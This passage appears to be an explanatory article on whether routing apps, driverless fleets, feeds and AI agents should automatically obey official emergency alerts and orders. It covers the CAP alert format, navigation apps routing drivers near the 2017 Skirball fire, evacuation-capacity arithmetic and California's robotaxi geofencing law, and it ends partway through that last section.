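# Should deployed AI systems automatically obey official emergency alerts and orders?

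## What official emergency signals are and how software receives them

Official emergency signals are the warnings, evacuation orders, road closures and emergency declarations that governments issue when a fire, flood, storm or other hazard threatens people. They used to reach the public only through sirens, broadcasts and officials going door to door, and people then decided how to respond. Governments now also send many of them as structured data, which software can read and act on before anyone sees them.

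Several kinds of software could act on such data. Routing apps such as Google Maps and Waze choose roads for human drivers. Driverless fleets are groups of cars, mostly robotaxis, that a company manages from a central system. Recommender feeds select and rank the posts people see on social media. Chatbots answer questions, and AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a ride, with little supervision. People disagree about whether these systems should show an official signal, weigh it, or obey it without asking anyone. They disagree partly because they use "emergency declaration" to mean four different things.

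### Declaration, alert, order and message

An *emergency declaration*, strictly speaking, is a legal act by which a president, governor, county board or city council gains special powers or funds. It does not by itself require anyone to evacuate. In the United States, the President usually declares a major disaster at a governor's request, often after the storm has passed and the state needs money for recovery.

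An *alert* is a message warning the public of a hazard, with or without advice on what to do. The National Weather Service can issue a tornado warning when no emergency declaration is in force, and it has no power to order an evacuation. The Congressional Research Service's primer *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) lists the President and any federal, state, local, territorial or tribal agency authorised by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) as senders of alerts.

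An *official order* has legal force and instructs people to leave, stay out of or avoid a place. State law determines who may issue one, and depending on the state that can be a governor, a mayor or a sheriff. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has tried to standardise the terms, after the wildfires of 2017 and 2018 showed that neighbouring jurisdictions used different words for the same thing. In Cal OES's *Evacuation Guidelines*, an evacuation order means an immediate threat to life and "a lawful order to leave now", and it closes the area to the public. An evacuation warning, one step below, means a potential threat, and people who need extra time or have animals to move should leave at that point. Cal OES's *Evacuation Warnings vs. Evacuation Orders* adds that a warning is not mandatory, but residents should assume an order could follow.

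Finally, a *machine-readable message* is a data file that can carry an alert, news of an order or notice of a declaration. The file is separate from the order it reports. A sheriff's order, for example, exists once the sheriff gives it, even if no one enters it into a computer.

Any of the four can occur without the others. Before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, Louisiana's governor announced the first mandatory evacuation of New Orleans at a press conference with the city's mayor. According to the Congressional Research Service, state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no alerts about the storm before landfall through the Emergency Alert System, the network that interrupts radio and television. Software connected to that network would have received the Weather Service's warnings but not the evacuation order.

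In the European Union, civil protection belongs mainly to the member states, so national, regional and local authorities declare emergencies, send alerts and order evacuations under their own laws. But the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 requires a member state that runs a public warning system to have mobile operators send its warnings to people in the affected area, or to use an equally effective alternative. In the United States, by contrast, a mobile carrier may decline to carry any alerts if it tells its customers.

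### Inside a CAP message

In 2006, in response to Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush ordered the creation of the present American alert system. It began operating in 2011 as the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). An agency submits one message to IPAWS, which checks it and passes it to broadcasters, weather radio, mobile carriers and internet services. This works because every message uses the same format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which the standards body OASIS maintains and the International Telecommunication Union has also adopted.

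In this invented example, a grass fire breaks out in Alder County, California. At 2:32 p.m. the sheriff orders everyone to leave the hills east of the main town, and a duty officer in the county's emergency office fills in a CAP message. The table lists the main fields as OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) defines them.

| Field | What it holds | Alder County's entry |
|---|---|---|
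| Sender | An identifier for the originator, unique worldwide | The county emergency office |
| Message type | Alert, Update or Cancel, plus two codes for acknowledging or rejecting a message | Alert |
| Urgency | Immediate, Expected (act within the hour), Future, Past, Unknown | Immediate |
| Severity | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown | Extreme |
| Certainty | Observed, Likely, Possible, Unlikely, Unknown | Observed |
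| Response type | A code for the recommended action, such as Shelter, Evacuate or Avoid | Evacuate |
| Area polygon | Latitude and longitude points that close a shape on the map | Eight points around the hills |
| Expiry | The time at which the information lapses | 8:32 p.m. |
| References | Sender, identifier and time of any earlier message this one changes | Empty |

A separate status field shows whether an alert is real, an exercise or a technical test. Software that doesn't check this field could trigger the evacuation of a town in response to a drill.

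The federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets a warning of imminent danger interrupt people's phones only if its urgency is Immediate or Expected, its severity is Extreme or Severe, and its certainty is Observed or Likely. OASIS defines Likely as a probability above roughly 50 percent, so an official can properly alert every phone in a district about an event that has a 45 percent chance of not happening. A person reading the alert might allow for that uncertainty, but a program that treats every phone alert as a fact will not, unless its designers have it read the certainty field.

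The references field is as important for software as the polygon. An Update replaces the earlier message named in that field, and a Cancel withdraws it. The standard gives the example of a false alarm in which officials send a cancellation, telephone dialling systems stop calling, and highway signs reset to normal. To respond the same way, the software in a car or an agent must record which alert led to which change, so that it can undo the right one.

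One CAP message can also contain different instructions for different places. In another of the standard's scenarios, an incident commander at an industrial fire issues a single alert that evacuates everyone within half a mile, tells people under the downwind plume to shelter indoors, and asks aircraft to stay above 2,500 feet. Software that applied the evacuation order to everyone covered by the alert would send people under the plume out into the smoke.

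### From the county office to a phone and a server

Before Alder County could send its message, it had to apply to FEMA, buy compatible software and obtain a digital certificate. FEMA recorded which types of event the county may send alerts about and which territory those alerts may cover. FEMA's *Web-Service Interface Design Guidance (IDG)* (2024), a draft manual for software developers, describes what happens when the officer presses send.

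The gateway first confirms that the certificate is valid and the county's account is active. It checks that the file follows the CAP format and that the polygon lies inside the county's authorised area. It then verifies the digital signature and stops processing if that fails. The alert's sending time must be within five minutes of the gateway's clock, and its expiry time must be later than its sending time. The gateway then checks whether the county may use its chosen event code, here EVI for "Evacuation Immediate", on each channel. A refusal on one channel doesn't block the others. These checks cover the sender's authority and the form of the file, but not whether there is a fire or whether the officer drew the polygon around the right area.

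For phones, the gateway converts the file into a Wireless Emergency Alert and sends it to the mobile carriers, whose towers broadcast it to every compatible phone in the area. Users don't need an app or a subscription. They can switch off local alerts but not national ones, and carriers take part voluntarily. The phone alert leaves out much of the CAP message. FEMA's field tables mark the headline, description and instruction as unused for phone alerts, which carry a separate short text that the officer writes. A phone alert must expire within 24 hours.

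This channel is still changing. President Trump has signed an act that adds satellite networks to it, according to Law360's *Trump Signs Law Updating Wireless Emergency Alert System*. McLane (2026) reported in August, in *From the Commission, WEA Questions and Other Matters*, that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers and broadcasters, has been asking how to make phone and broadcast alerts more effective.

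The path to an app's servers is simpler. A company signs an agreement with FEMA and gets free access to a feed of every public alert in full CAP form, including the fields that phone alerts leave out. An agency can keep a message off broadcast, weather radio or phones, but not off the public feed. According to FEMA's *IPAWS All-Hazards Information Feed*, an alert stays on the feed for 30 minutes or until it expires, whichever comes first. Alder County's message therefore disappears at about 3:02 p.m., although it remains in effect until 8:32. A server that checks once an hour may never see it, and a server that treats its disappearance as an all-clear will drop the evacuation message five and a half hours early.

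Once a company has the file, it decides what to do with it. FEMA's published conditions for the feed forbid companies to use alerts in advertising or overload the servers, but don't require them to change a route or stop a car.

Machines already act on CAP messages. OASIS describes the format's main purpose as providing a single input that activates warning systems of every kind, and sirens and highway signs respond to it with no further human decision. The National Weather Service's *About NWS CAP* lists mobile apps and digital highway signs among the uses of the agency's watches and warnings. All of this equipment passes the warning on, whereas a routing app or a robotaxi would use it to change where somebody goes.

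### What the message leaves out

A CAP message provides little information for that kind of decision. It has no field for which roads remain open, which way to drive or where the shelters are. A county can put these details in the instruction field, but that field is free text written for people. Even the Evacuate code relies on this text, since OASIS defines it as relocating "as instructed in" that field.

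CAP has no field for what a machine should do. It does have a general-purpose field, called the parameter, which can hold any item the sender and receiver have agreed on. Governments and fleet operators could agree on a code meaning "driverless vehicles keep out" and send it there, but the standard doesn't define one.

The event codes also don't show an alert's legal force. EVI is the only code naming evacuation among those FEMA lists for local agencies, so the codes can't express California's distinction between an evacuation warning and an evacuation order. A county that wants to send a warning has to choose a broader code, such as Fire Warning or Civil Emergency Message, or use EVI more loosely than intended, and then explain the difference in the text. This is less of an obstacle than it was when the standard appeared in 2010, because language models can read the text, but they can also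 misinterpret it.

The expiry time is probably the easiest field to misread. It marks when the information in the message lapses, but under California's terms an evacuation order lasts until officials formally announce that they have lifted it, which may be a week later. If Alder County's officer forgets to send a fresh message at 8:32 p.m., every computer that relies on the expiry field will treat the hills as open while the sheriff's order still stands. Software could also treat an order as active after officials lift it, because CAP makes the expiry time optional and lets each recipient decide when a message without one stops counting. IPAWS requires the field, but CAP systems elsewhere may not.

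### Road closures travel separately

A routing program most needs information about whether a particular road is open, which mostly comes through other channels. Transport agencies keep their own closure records and publish them as data feeds. The Work Zone Data Exchange, a format that the US Department of Transportation sponsors, describes roadworks as lines along a road, with a direction, start and end times, and the effect on traffic, such as all lanes closed. European road authorities have a comparable standard, DATEX II. A line along a known road is far more useful for routing than a polygon covering an area, because the program can remove exactly that stretch from its map.

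Agencies also deal directly with mapping companies. According to the mapping-software company Esri, Waze began setting data standards for closures and incidents in 2014 and offered governments its drivers' reports in exchange for data on closures and crashes. Waze's current partner programme, Waze for Cities, works the same way. In July 2026, Esri's *ArcGIS Users Can Provide Road Closure Data to Additional Consumer Apps* announced that an agency can register one closure layer with Waze for Cities and have both Waze and Google Maps use it. Apple Maps and TomTom had already joined Esri's sharing arrangement. More than 100 communities were sharing closures this way, a small share of local governments, given that the United States alone has about 3,000 counties.

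Waze receives evacuation zones separately, by email. Officials send the company map files of the zones, then email again with the start and end times when they activate one, according to Waze's help page. So in Alder County, one decision by the sheriff creates three separate tasks: the CAP message, the zone email and the closure layer. Different offices may do them at different times, and the CAP message doesn't trigger the other two.

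Road closures also lose detail before they reach software. Under Cal OES's categories, a hard closure admits only fire crews and police, a soft closure also admits repair and utility crews, and a resident-only closure lets people return to their homes. Whether a driver may enter therefore depends on who they are, and an ordinary routing app doesn't have that information.

### Four levels of deference

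Software can do very little or a great deal with these signals, and Waze covers most of that range. A driver whose destination is in an active evacuation zone gets a notice and must confirm or cancel the trip. If Waze received the zone's outline in advance, it routes drivers who are passing through around the zone by default. They can still choose the faster road through it, unless that road is marked as closed in Waze.

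These correspond to *display*, *soft penalty* and *hard constraint*. At the level of display, the system shows the signal and leaves its own choices as they were. A soft penalty makes an option less likely without removing it, and a hard constraint rules the option out. For a routing program the difference comes down to one number. Suppose it picks the route with the lowest score, where

score = travel time + *p* × (kilometres inside the zone).

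Suppose a routing program adds a penalty of *p* minutes for each kilometre of a route inside the zone. One route takes 20 minutes and crosses 5 kilometres of the zone, while a detour around it takes 35 minutes. If *p* is zero, the order has no effect on the route, even if the program displays a warning. If *p* is more than 3 minutes per kilometre, the program chooses the detour. An infinite *p* is a hard constraint that rules out any route through the zone. CAP messages have no field for *p*, so somebody has to choose it.

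If routing software bans all roads in the polygon, a resident of the Alder County hills who is already inside gets no route out, unless the programmers exempted trips that start there. If the software applies a finite penalty to those roads instead, the resident still gets the quickest way out.

At the remaining level, *action taken without being asked*, the system starts something that no user requested. California law provides for one such case, the emergency geofencing message, which an emergency official can send to direct driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Soft penalties, hard constraints and unrequested action are all forms of automatic deference whenever no human approves the change. The table applies the levels to Alder County's order.

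| Level | Routing app | Driverless fleet | Recommender feed | Chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the zone on the map | Tells the passenger about the order | Pins the order above other posts | Mentions the order in its answer |
| Soft penalty | Defaults to the detour | Prefers pick-ups outside the zone | Ranks posts that contradict the order lower | Suggests another destination, but books the ride if the user insists |
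| Hard constraint | Offers no route over a closed road | Accepts no trips into the zone | Shows no posts that contradict the order | Will not book a ride into the zone |
| Action without being asked | Starts directions out of the zone | Drives its empty cars out | Sends a notification to people who had not opened the app | Cancels the user's delivery and books a ride out |

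## How routing apps have sent drivers into danger

A routing program treats the map as a network of road segments and searches for the route with the lowest total weight. Each segment's weight is mostly its expected travel time, which the program estimates from phones. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes the usual method, in which the app's operator pools the speeds and locations of all the devices it monitors to estimate how congested each road is. If congestion ahead will significantly lengthen a trip, the app may offer the driver a quicker route. Companies also add their own preferences. According to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), Waze was known for giving short trips a very high priority and main roads a lower one, which favours residential streets whenever the main road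 is slow.

This method goes wrong in an evacuation. When residents leave a canyon and police stop other cars from entering, the road through it empties. Speed data alone can't distinguish a road emptied by a fire from one that is always quiet. Everyone else crowds onto the freeway and slows it down, which leaves the dangerous road as the faster route.

Suppose the jammed freeway takes 45 minutes and the emptied canyon road takes 15, including 6 inside the fire zone. An app with no information about the fire picks the canyon road because it is faster. If the app has the zone's outline and adds a soft penalty of λ minutes for each minute spent inside, the canyon road counts as 15 + 6λ minutes. That total is less than 45 when λ is below 5, so the app still sends drivers through the fire zone. A hard constraint removes the canyon road from the search, and the app chooses the freeway however slow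 it gets.

With λ set to 5, one minute in a fire zone counts the same as five extra minutes in traffic. Few drivers would accept that if they could see flames. A penalty that low makes more sense when the zone is drawn wide and most of it isn't burning. For example, if a minute on a burning road deserves a penalty of 100, and a given road in the zone has a 5 percent chance of burning, the expected penalty is 5.

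The threshold also rises as the freeway slows. If the freeway takes *T* minutes, the app picks the canyon whenever λ is below (*T* − 15)/6. A λ of 6 would keep drivers out of the canyon when the freeway takes 45 minutes, but if the freeway takes an hour, the threshold rises to 7.5 and the app starts sending them in. Evacuations make jams longer, so a fixed penalty is weakest when drivers most need it. And if officials close the freeway without marking the canyon as closed, no finite penalty will keep drivers out of the canyon unless there is a third route. Something close to this happened in Los Angeles in December 2017.

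### The Skirball and Creek fires

*California Fires* (Gray, 2017) reported that day that the Skirball fire broke out at about 5 a.m. on Wednesday, 6 December, beside Interstate 405 at Mulholland Drive. Three other major fires, including the Creek fire, were already burning in Los Angeles and Ventura counties. Officials closed the northbound 405 from Interstate 10 to Highway 101. The freeway is the main link between the San Fernando Valley and the jobs on the city's west side, and its closure sent thousands of drivers looking for a way through the hills (Carrier Management, 2017).

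The most detailed account comes from a *USA Today* reporter covering the fires, whose story KARE 11 (2017) also carried. At midmorning the reporter asked Waze for another way to the Getty Center, a museum beside the closed freeway. The app suggested back streets through Bel Air, turning onto Bellagio Road. A police officer at the intersection stopped drivers from going through the Bel Air gates because the road led into the fire. Waze did not show the roadblock or the fire.

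Other drivers complained on Twitter. One wrote that Waze had offered a route through a wildfire off the 405 to save 8 minutes. If that route spent 6 minutes in the zone and the app had held the zone's outline, even a light penalty, any λ above 1.33, would have cancelled the saving. Another driver found that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still routed traffic along the closed freeway. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) also reported that officials at blocked roads had to turn back drivers who had followed their apps there.

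These complaints describe two different mistakes. The apps directed some drivers along a closed freeway and others around it, through streets that residents had just left. Promptly recording the freeway closure would have corrected the first mistake, but it would probably have sent more drivers through those streets.

The police warning was milder than many headlines suggested. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Los Angeles Police Department had told drivers to avoid navigation apps. When a reporter called on Thursday, the department first said it was still deciding what to advise, according to CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017). A spokesman then said people could keep using the apps, but "with caution anywhere near the fires", and should obey roadblocks. The spokesman told Slate that not every app necessarily had the problem and declined to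 name any on the record.

By then thousands of residents were under evacuation orders, officers were standing at the main junctions, and the mayor had declared local emergencies on 5 and 6 December. Little of this information had reached the apps. LAist reported that nobody had sent them the borders of the evacuation zone. Waze did receive road closures, but only after several checks that began with officers in the field. The city's transport department had no arrangement with Google Maps, which picked up some alerts from Waze. So an app programmed to obey every official closure it received would still have sent the *USA Today* reporter up Bellagio Road. Obeying the emergency declarations wouldn't have helped either, because a citywide declaration doesn't identify which streets to avoid.

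Waze's reply was mainly about speed. A spokeswoman told *USA Today* that on an ordinary day the app would have marked such neighbourhoods off limits within an hour or two, and that the company had "worked really hard Wednesday afternoon" to correct its maps. The fire had started before dawn, so many of those corrections came at least seven hours after it began. Waze also complained that the police were relying on information from Wednesday morning, which was true but didn't help people who had been driving then.

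The number of closed road segments in the app rose quickly after that. Reports on Thursday put it at about 110 and then 150. By Friday afternoon it was about 443, along with 22 shelters, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). Part of the increase must reflect the spread of the fires and part the backlog, but the totals don't separate the two. Waze said that "the process worked as efficiently as it could". If so, the main problem was the time it took for road closures to reach the app, and a stricter rule inside the app would not have shortened it.

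Once the apps received the road closures, they applied them as a hard constraint but didn't display the reason. On Thursday, *USA Today* asked for directions from Los Angeles to Santa Paula, a trip that normally uses two highways. Waze sent the driver along back roads, and Google Maps and Apple Maps gave similar routes. None of them mentioned the fires. Google had a fire map and an emergency alert at the time, but it showed them in its search engine. The apps therefore gave drivers no reason to be careful on the detour, where the data might already be out of date.

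On 8 December, Koretz (2017), the city councilman whose district included Bel Air, introduced a motion about the apps. He wrote that they had recommended streets in evacuated areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic", and that users couldn't tell whether a suggested route lay in the path of a fire. He asked the fire and transport departments to report on their efforts to work with app developers. Koretz told City News Service, in a story on MyNewsLA, that the diverted cars had also congested streets that officials were trying to clear for evacuees and fire engines. He thought "a simple change in the program code" would prevent a repeat. The code would have been simple, but it needed an outline of the evacuation zone, which the city hadn't sent.

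The city was slow to follow up. In July 2018 the motion was still in committee, and the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018), whose board had backed it 22–0, asked the city to take it up again. In November 2019 the city council approved a different motion, sponsored by Councilmember Paul Krekorian, calling for an ordinance on navigation apps. Los Angeles City Council District 2's *Krekorian Sponsors Mobile Apps Ordinance To Ease Traffic* (2019) cited the Skirball fire as a reason, though it focused mainly on everyday traffic on side streets. Krekorian had earlier failed to get Waze to drop some of the small streets near the 405.

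### Floods, snow and broken roads since 2017

Later cases differ in whether officials had closed a road, and which road they had closed. In September 2018, as Hurricane Florence flooded the Carolinas, North Carolina's transport department warned that navigation systems were directing people onto roads it had already confirmed as closed or flooded. An app that promptly received and obeyed the state's list of closures would have kept drivers off those roads, but not off roads that had flooded since the last inspection. Mitchell argues in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* that even a short delay in closure data shows the public the wrong route.

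Snow tends to produce the opposite problem. In late December 2021, heavy snow closed Interstate 80 across California's Sierra Nevada, and apps sent drivers onto unploughed mountain roads. The apps had correctly excluded the highway, but the next-best route was a minor road that nobody had marked as closed. To prevent this, officials would have to mark the side roads as closed in the data at the same time as the highway, or the companies would have to add a winter penalty to roads that are not ploughed.

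In November 2026 the California Highway Patrol's office in Truckee, on the same interstate, was still reminding drivers not to use GPS shortcuts to avoid chain controls, as 2 News Nevada's *Don't let GPS lead you into a snowbank, CHP warns drivers* (2026) reported. Chain controls are stretches of road where vehicles need tyre chains in bad weather. A driver without chains who uses an app to avoid the checkpoint is getting round an official restriction, and the side road may be in worse condition than the highway.

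Some wrong turns involve no official instruction. On 19 November 2023 Google Maps offered drivers going home from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) reports that Google apologised, and that an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app in the summer of 2026. In November 2024 three men died in Uttar Pradesh, India, when their car went off a bridge that floods had partly destroyed. Police investigated whether Google Maps had led them there. The bridge had been broken for months, but the map still showed it as a through road. The collapsed bridge in North Carolina where Philip Paxson died in 2022 was also still mapped as a through road.

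In the table, "obedience" means that the app never routes anyone over a road that official data marks as closed.

| Case | Official instruction at that moment | Usable data in the app | Would obedience have kept drivers out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skirball fire, Wednesday morning | Evacuation orders, roadblocks, freeway closure | No zone outline, and street closures still going through checks | No |
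| Southern California fires, Thursday and Friday | The same, with more roads closed | Yes, for 110 road segments rising to 443 | Yes, on those segments |
| Hurricane Florence, 2018 | Closures the state had confirmed | Late or missing | Yes, if the state's list had arrived in time |
| Sierra Nevada snow, 2021 | Closure of Interstate 80 | Yes for the interstate, none for the side roads | No, the closure led to the detour |
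| Mojave Desert, 2023 | No reported closure of the track | None | No |
| Uttar Pradesh bridge, 2024 | No effective closure | None | No |

Automatically obeying official alerts and orders would help in two of the six cases, and in both the benefit depends on how quickly the data arrives. In the Mojave and Uttar Pradesh cases, the apps needed better maps. These are only a few cases that made the news, so the proportions mean little. The differences between the failures are more informative, because a rule that fixes one kind of failure can make another worse.

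### When everyone gets the same directions

A routing app advises thousands of drivers at once, and in an evacuation they compete for the same few exits.

Suppose a town threatened by fire has two roads out, one carrying 1,200 cars an hour and the other 800. With both open, 4,000 cars can leave in 2 hours. If officials order the smaller road closed, the same cars need 3 hours 20 minutes, so the last one leaves 80 minutes later. The closure is plainly worth that delay if the fire is already on the smaller road, but it could be the more dangerous choice if the fire is moving towards the cars queuing on the larger one.

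The timing of a closure also matters. Suppose the fire will cross the smaller road after exactly one hour. If officials close the road at that moment, 2,000 cars have already left and the remaining 2,000 need another hour and 40 minutes on the larger road, so the town is empty after 2 hours 40 minutes. If they close it at the start, the evacuation takes 40 minutes longer, and if they close it late, cars drive into the fire. An app that obeys automatically follows the officials' timing even when it is bad.

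A mistaken closure that officials later withdraw has a smaller effect. While the smaller road is shut, the town loses 40% (800/2,000) of its exit capacity. A half-hour closure therefore delays the last car by 12 minutes, provided that every app reopens the road as soon as officials do.

The town can also lose time with both roads open if drivers divide badly between them. To finish in 2 hours, 2,400 cars must take the larger road and 1,600 the smaller. If 3,000 take the larger road because drivers know it better, that road takes two and a half hours to clear, while the smaller one clears in an hour and a quarter. If everyone takes the larger road, the evacuation lasts 3 hours 20 minutes, the same as if officials had closed the smaller one.

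Live directions could fix this by sending more people to the emptier road, but they can also send too many. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour set out and the app's traffic data is ten minutes old. For those ten minutes, the app sends every driver to the empty road. About 333 cars arrive there and only 133 get through, which leaves 200 in a queue that takes 15 minutes to clear. Meanwhile, the larger road is unused. Real apps update faster and not everyone follows them, so the imbalance would be smaller, but fresh data matters here for the same reason it matters for closures.

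Drivers from outside can also take up road space that residents need. If 300 cars an hour of diverted through-traffic use the smaller exit, it has room for only 1,700 residents' cars an hour instead of 2,000, and the residents' evacuation takes about 2 hours 21 minutes. This example illustrates Koretz's second complaint. A hard constraint on entering the zone would help the residents even if none of the diverted drivers came near the fire.

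Apps have filled small roads to this extent outside emergencies. In 2017 they repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents couldn't get out of their driveways. In October 2024 travellers in the Italian mountains followed Google Maps off a congested highway and got stuck in jams that ran through the villages. In September 2026 a false closure of the A9 in Scotland had the same effect on three Perthshire villages (Loupia, 2026, *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*).

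The AI Incident Database's *Incident 22*, a record of the Skirball case, links to a 2019 entry about an allegation that Waze frequently routed drivers through Los Gatos, California, and blocked the town's only wildfire escape route. If a fire started during such a jam, the road would be blocked before any official issued an evacuation order, so an app that waited for the order would act too late to prevent the jam. To keep the road clear, the company would need a standing limit on through-traffic, perhaps one that applies on days of high fire danger.

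### Google's test in ten cities

There is good evidence that a company can deliberately spread traffic out. A Google Research team changed Google Maps routing in ten large US cities over six months and published the results in *Nature Cities* in June 2026 as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. In each city, the team picked roughly 100 regularly congested road segments and added a penalty to them in the routing program, which made it more likely to choose other roads with similar travel times (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). This is a soft penalty like λ, but for crowded roads instead of dangerous ones.

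The team switched the penalty on and off for the whole city on alternating days and compared the two sets of days. This suits the question better than randomizing individual trips, because one driver's detour changes the traffic for everyone else. The penalty altered under 2 percent of the trips Google observed. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of around 2 percent. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by around 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent in the morning and afternoon peaks. The roads that took the extra cars didn't slow down enough to cancel the benefit, and drivers who didn't use Google Maps also benefited.

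Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes further results from the news site SFGate. Travel times fell by 0.7 percent. The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where speeds on the targeted highways rose by about 4.6 percent. Michael Manville, a UCLA urban planning professor who took no part in the study, called it "a pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea". Alexandre Bayen, one of its co-authors, warned that a larger improvement would tempt more people to drive, which would cancel the gain. That concern matters less in an evacuation, because the number of people who need to leave doesn't depend much on traffic.

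Other differences make it hard to apply the result to evacuations. The test ran on weekdays, on familiar bottlenecks, and diverted drivers only where a similar alternative existed. In the two-exit town, changing a split of 3,000 and 1,000 to the best one means moving 600 of the 4,000 cars, or 15 percent, more than seven times the share of trips that Google altered. Many of those drivers would be leaving a familiar road for an unfamiliar one, perhaps with smoke in view. And no one could ethically repeat the experiment in a real fire by switching the evacuation routes on alternate days.

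Traffic authorities haven't prepared much for this kind of coordination either. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* noted in 2022 that their control strategies, such as retiming signals, did not yet account for drivers being rerouted by apps. An emergency office may therefore assign a road to one district while the apps send half the cars somewhere else. Automatic deference could help here, but only if the office could send the apps its whole plan, including who should use which exit, and not just a list of closed roads.

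The test is also relevant to the objection that apps should leave routing to the driver. Google was already changing some people's directions to improve traffic as a whole, and it declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers. A company that does this to save a few seconds can't easily argue that adjusting routes for an evacuation would be an unprecedented intrusion, though it could fairly say that a mistake during an evacuation would do much more harm.

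### Counting the harm

Most of what is known about apps in disasters comes from anecdotes, and there are fewer of them than the coverage suggests. The AI Incident Database lists 22 reports under the Skirball case, but the *USA Today* story appears under three outlets' names, and two other reports are short summaries of it. Three Southern California newspapers ran the same article. According to the entry's description, Waze led drivers into the fires "as they tried to evacuate the area", but the detailed accounts from that Wednesday mostly concern commuters and a reporter trying to get past a closed freeway. None of those drivers reported an injury.

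To estimate the risk, we would need to know how many trips the apps guided near the fires, how many of those trips entered a closed area, and how many drivers would have gone in without an app. We would also need to count the trips that went well. Some people surely escaped faster because an app showed them a road they didn't know, but news stories didn't cover those trips. Waze's claim at the time that it was the only resource offering real-time routing and up-to-date evacuation routes is as hard to check as the claim that it endangered people.

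The companies could answer much of this from their own records. They could rerun the route requests from a past fire with the official closures added after 10 minutes, an hour or five hours, and count how many suggested routes still cross the zone. They could also use these reruns to see how long the remaining exits would take to clear under each rule.

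## The case for making machines obey official orders

Fire departments, police and legislators, especially in California, argue that driverless fleets should act on an official's instruction at once, without weighing it against anything else, because a robotaxi has no driver to see an officer's signal. When Waze sent a reporter towards the Skirball fire, a police officer at the junction could still turn the car back because a person was driving it.

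San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), described several problems with driverless cars in a December letter that it prepared with the city's police and fire departments. Traffic officers often reported that the cars pulled around them when they tried to close a lane. Police who clear the way for a motorcade use whistles, shouts and hand signals, and the cars responded so unreliably that the police department had to place one motorcycle officer in front of each car. At an overturned vehicle near a freeway on-ramp, firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped close by. They couldn't tell whether the cars would stay put, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured.

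Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has made the same complaint nationally. In a letter to the industry on 8 July 2026, he described "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars interfering with police, ambulances and fire engines, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes, and some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Axios took Waymo to be the main target. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was then running driverless cars in 11 American cities.

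### Why officials want obedience

Officials argue first that they have information that a robotaxi can't get. Its cameras may show an empty lane when the fire captain knows that a second engine is about to come down it. If the software weighs the captain's instruction against what the cameras show, it will tend to overrule the captain in the cases where the captain knows more.

Supporters also want the same rule for every company, because a crew at a fire has no time to remember how each firm's cars behave. A police officer can get into a Waymo and drive it away, for example, but Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel.

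Obeying official orders automatically could also save time. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a video from a shooting in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo stopped sideways during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car to contact the company. The officer needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, but that is still slow for someone with a gunshot wound. An instruction to keep out of the street, sent when the shooting began, might have prevented the car from getting there.

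Finally, supporters argue that a public authority should outrank a company's software, which picks routes to serve passengers and keep cars earning money. In his office's press release, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, California state senator Dave Cortese said, "We should never allow technology to move faster than public safety". He added that responders need a direct line to someone who can act, "not a corporate voicemail". ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that Kevin Mullin, who represents San Mateo in Congress, wants nationwide standards on the subject and introduced a bill in July 2026.

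A rough calculation shows why firefighters may see little harm in obedience. Suppose an official closes four blocks to robotaxis for an hour, delaying 20 passengers by 5 minutes each, or 100 minutes in all. If the crews need the closure, it saves an ambulance 10 minutes. If each of those minutes matters as much to the patient as 100 minutes in a taxi, a needed closure saves the equivalent of 1,000 taxi minutes. Obeying every closure then does more good than harm if more than one in ten is needed.

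But suppose the closure covers a third of the city and delays 2,000 passengers by 20 minutes each. The delays now total 40,000 minutes, and the closure has to save 40 ambulances 10 minutes each to make up for them. If some of the passengers are trying to escape a fire, the closure could also put their lives at risk. So the argument is much stronger for closing the area around a crash or a burning building than for closing a whole district, and the fire and police departments mostly describe crashes and burning buildings.

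### California's two-minute rule

California has put the argument into law more fully than anywhere else. In 2024 it passed Assembly Member Ting's bill, which added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code. That section created the emergency geofencing message and took effect on 1 July 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB1777* (2024) lists two Democratic sponsors and one Republican for the bill.

Many people may send such an order. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, an "emergency response official" includes, "but is not limited to", emergency dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. A patrol officer or a paramedic therefore qualifies, and the section doesn't require a supervisor's approval. This fits poorly with the argument from elected authority, because the people who use the rule are usually unelected, although an elected legislature wrote it.

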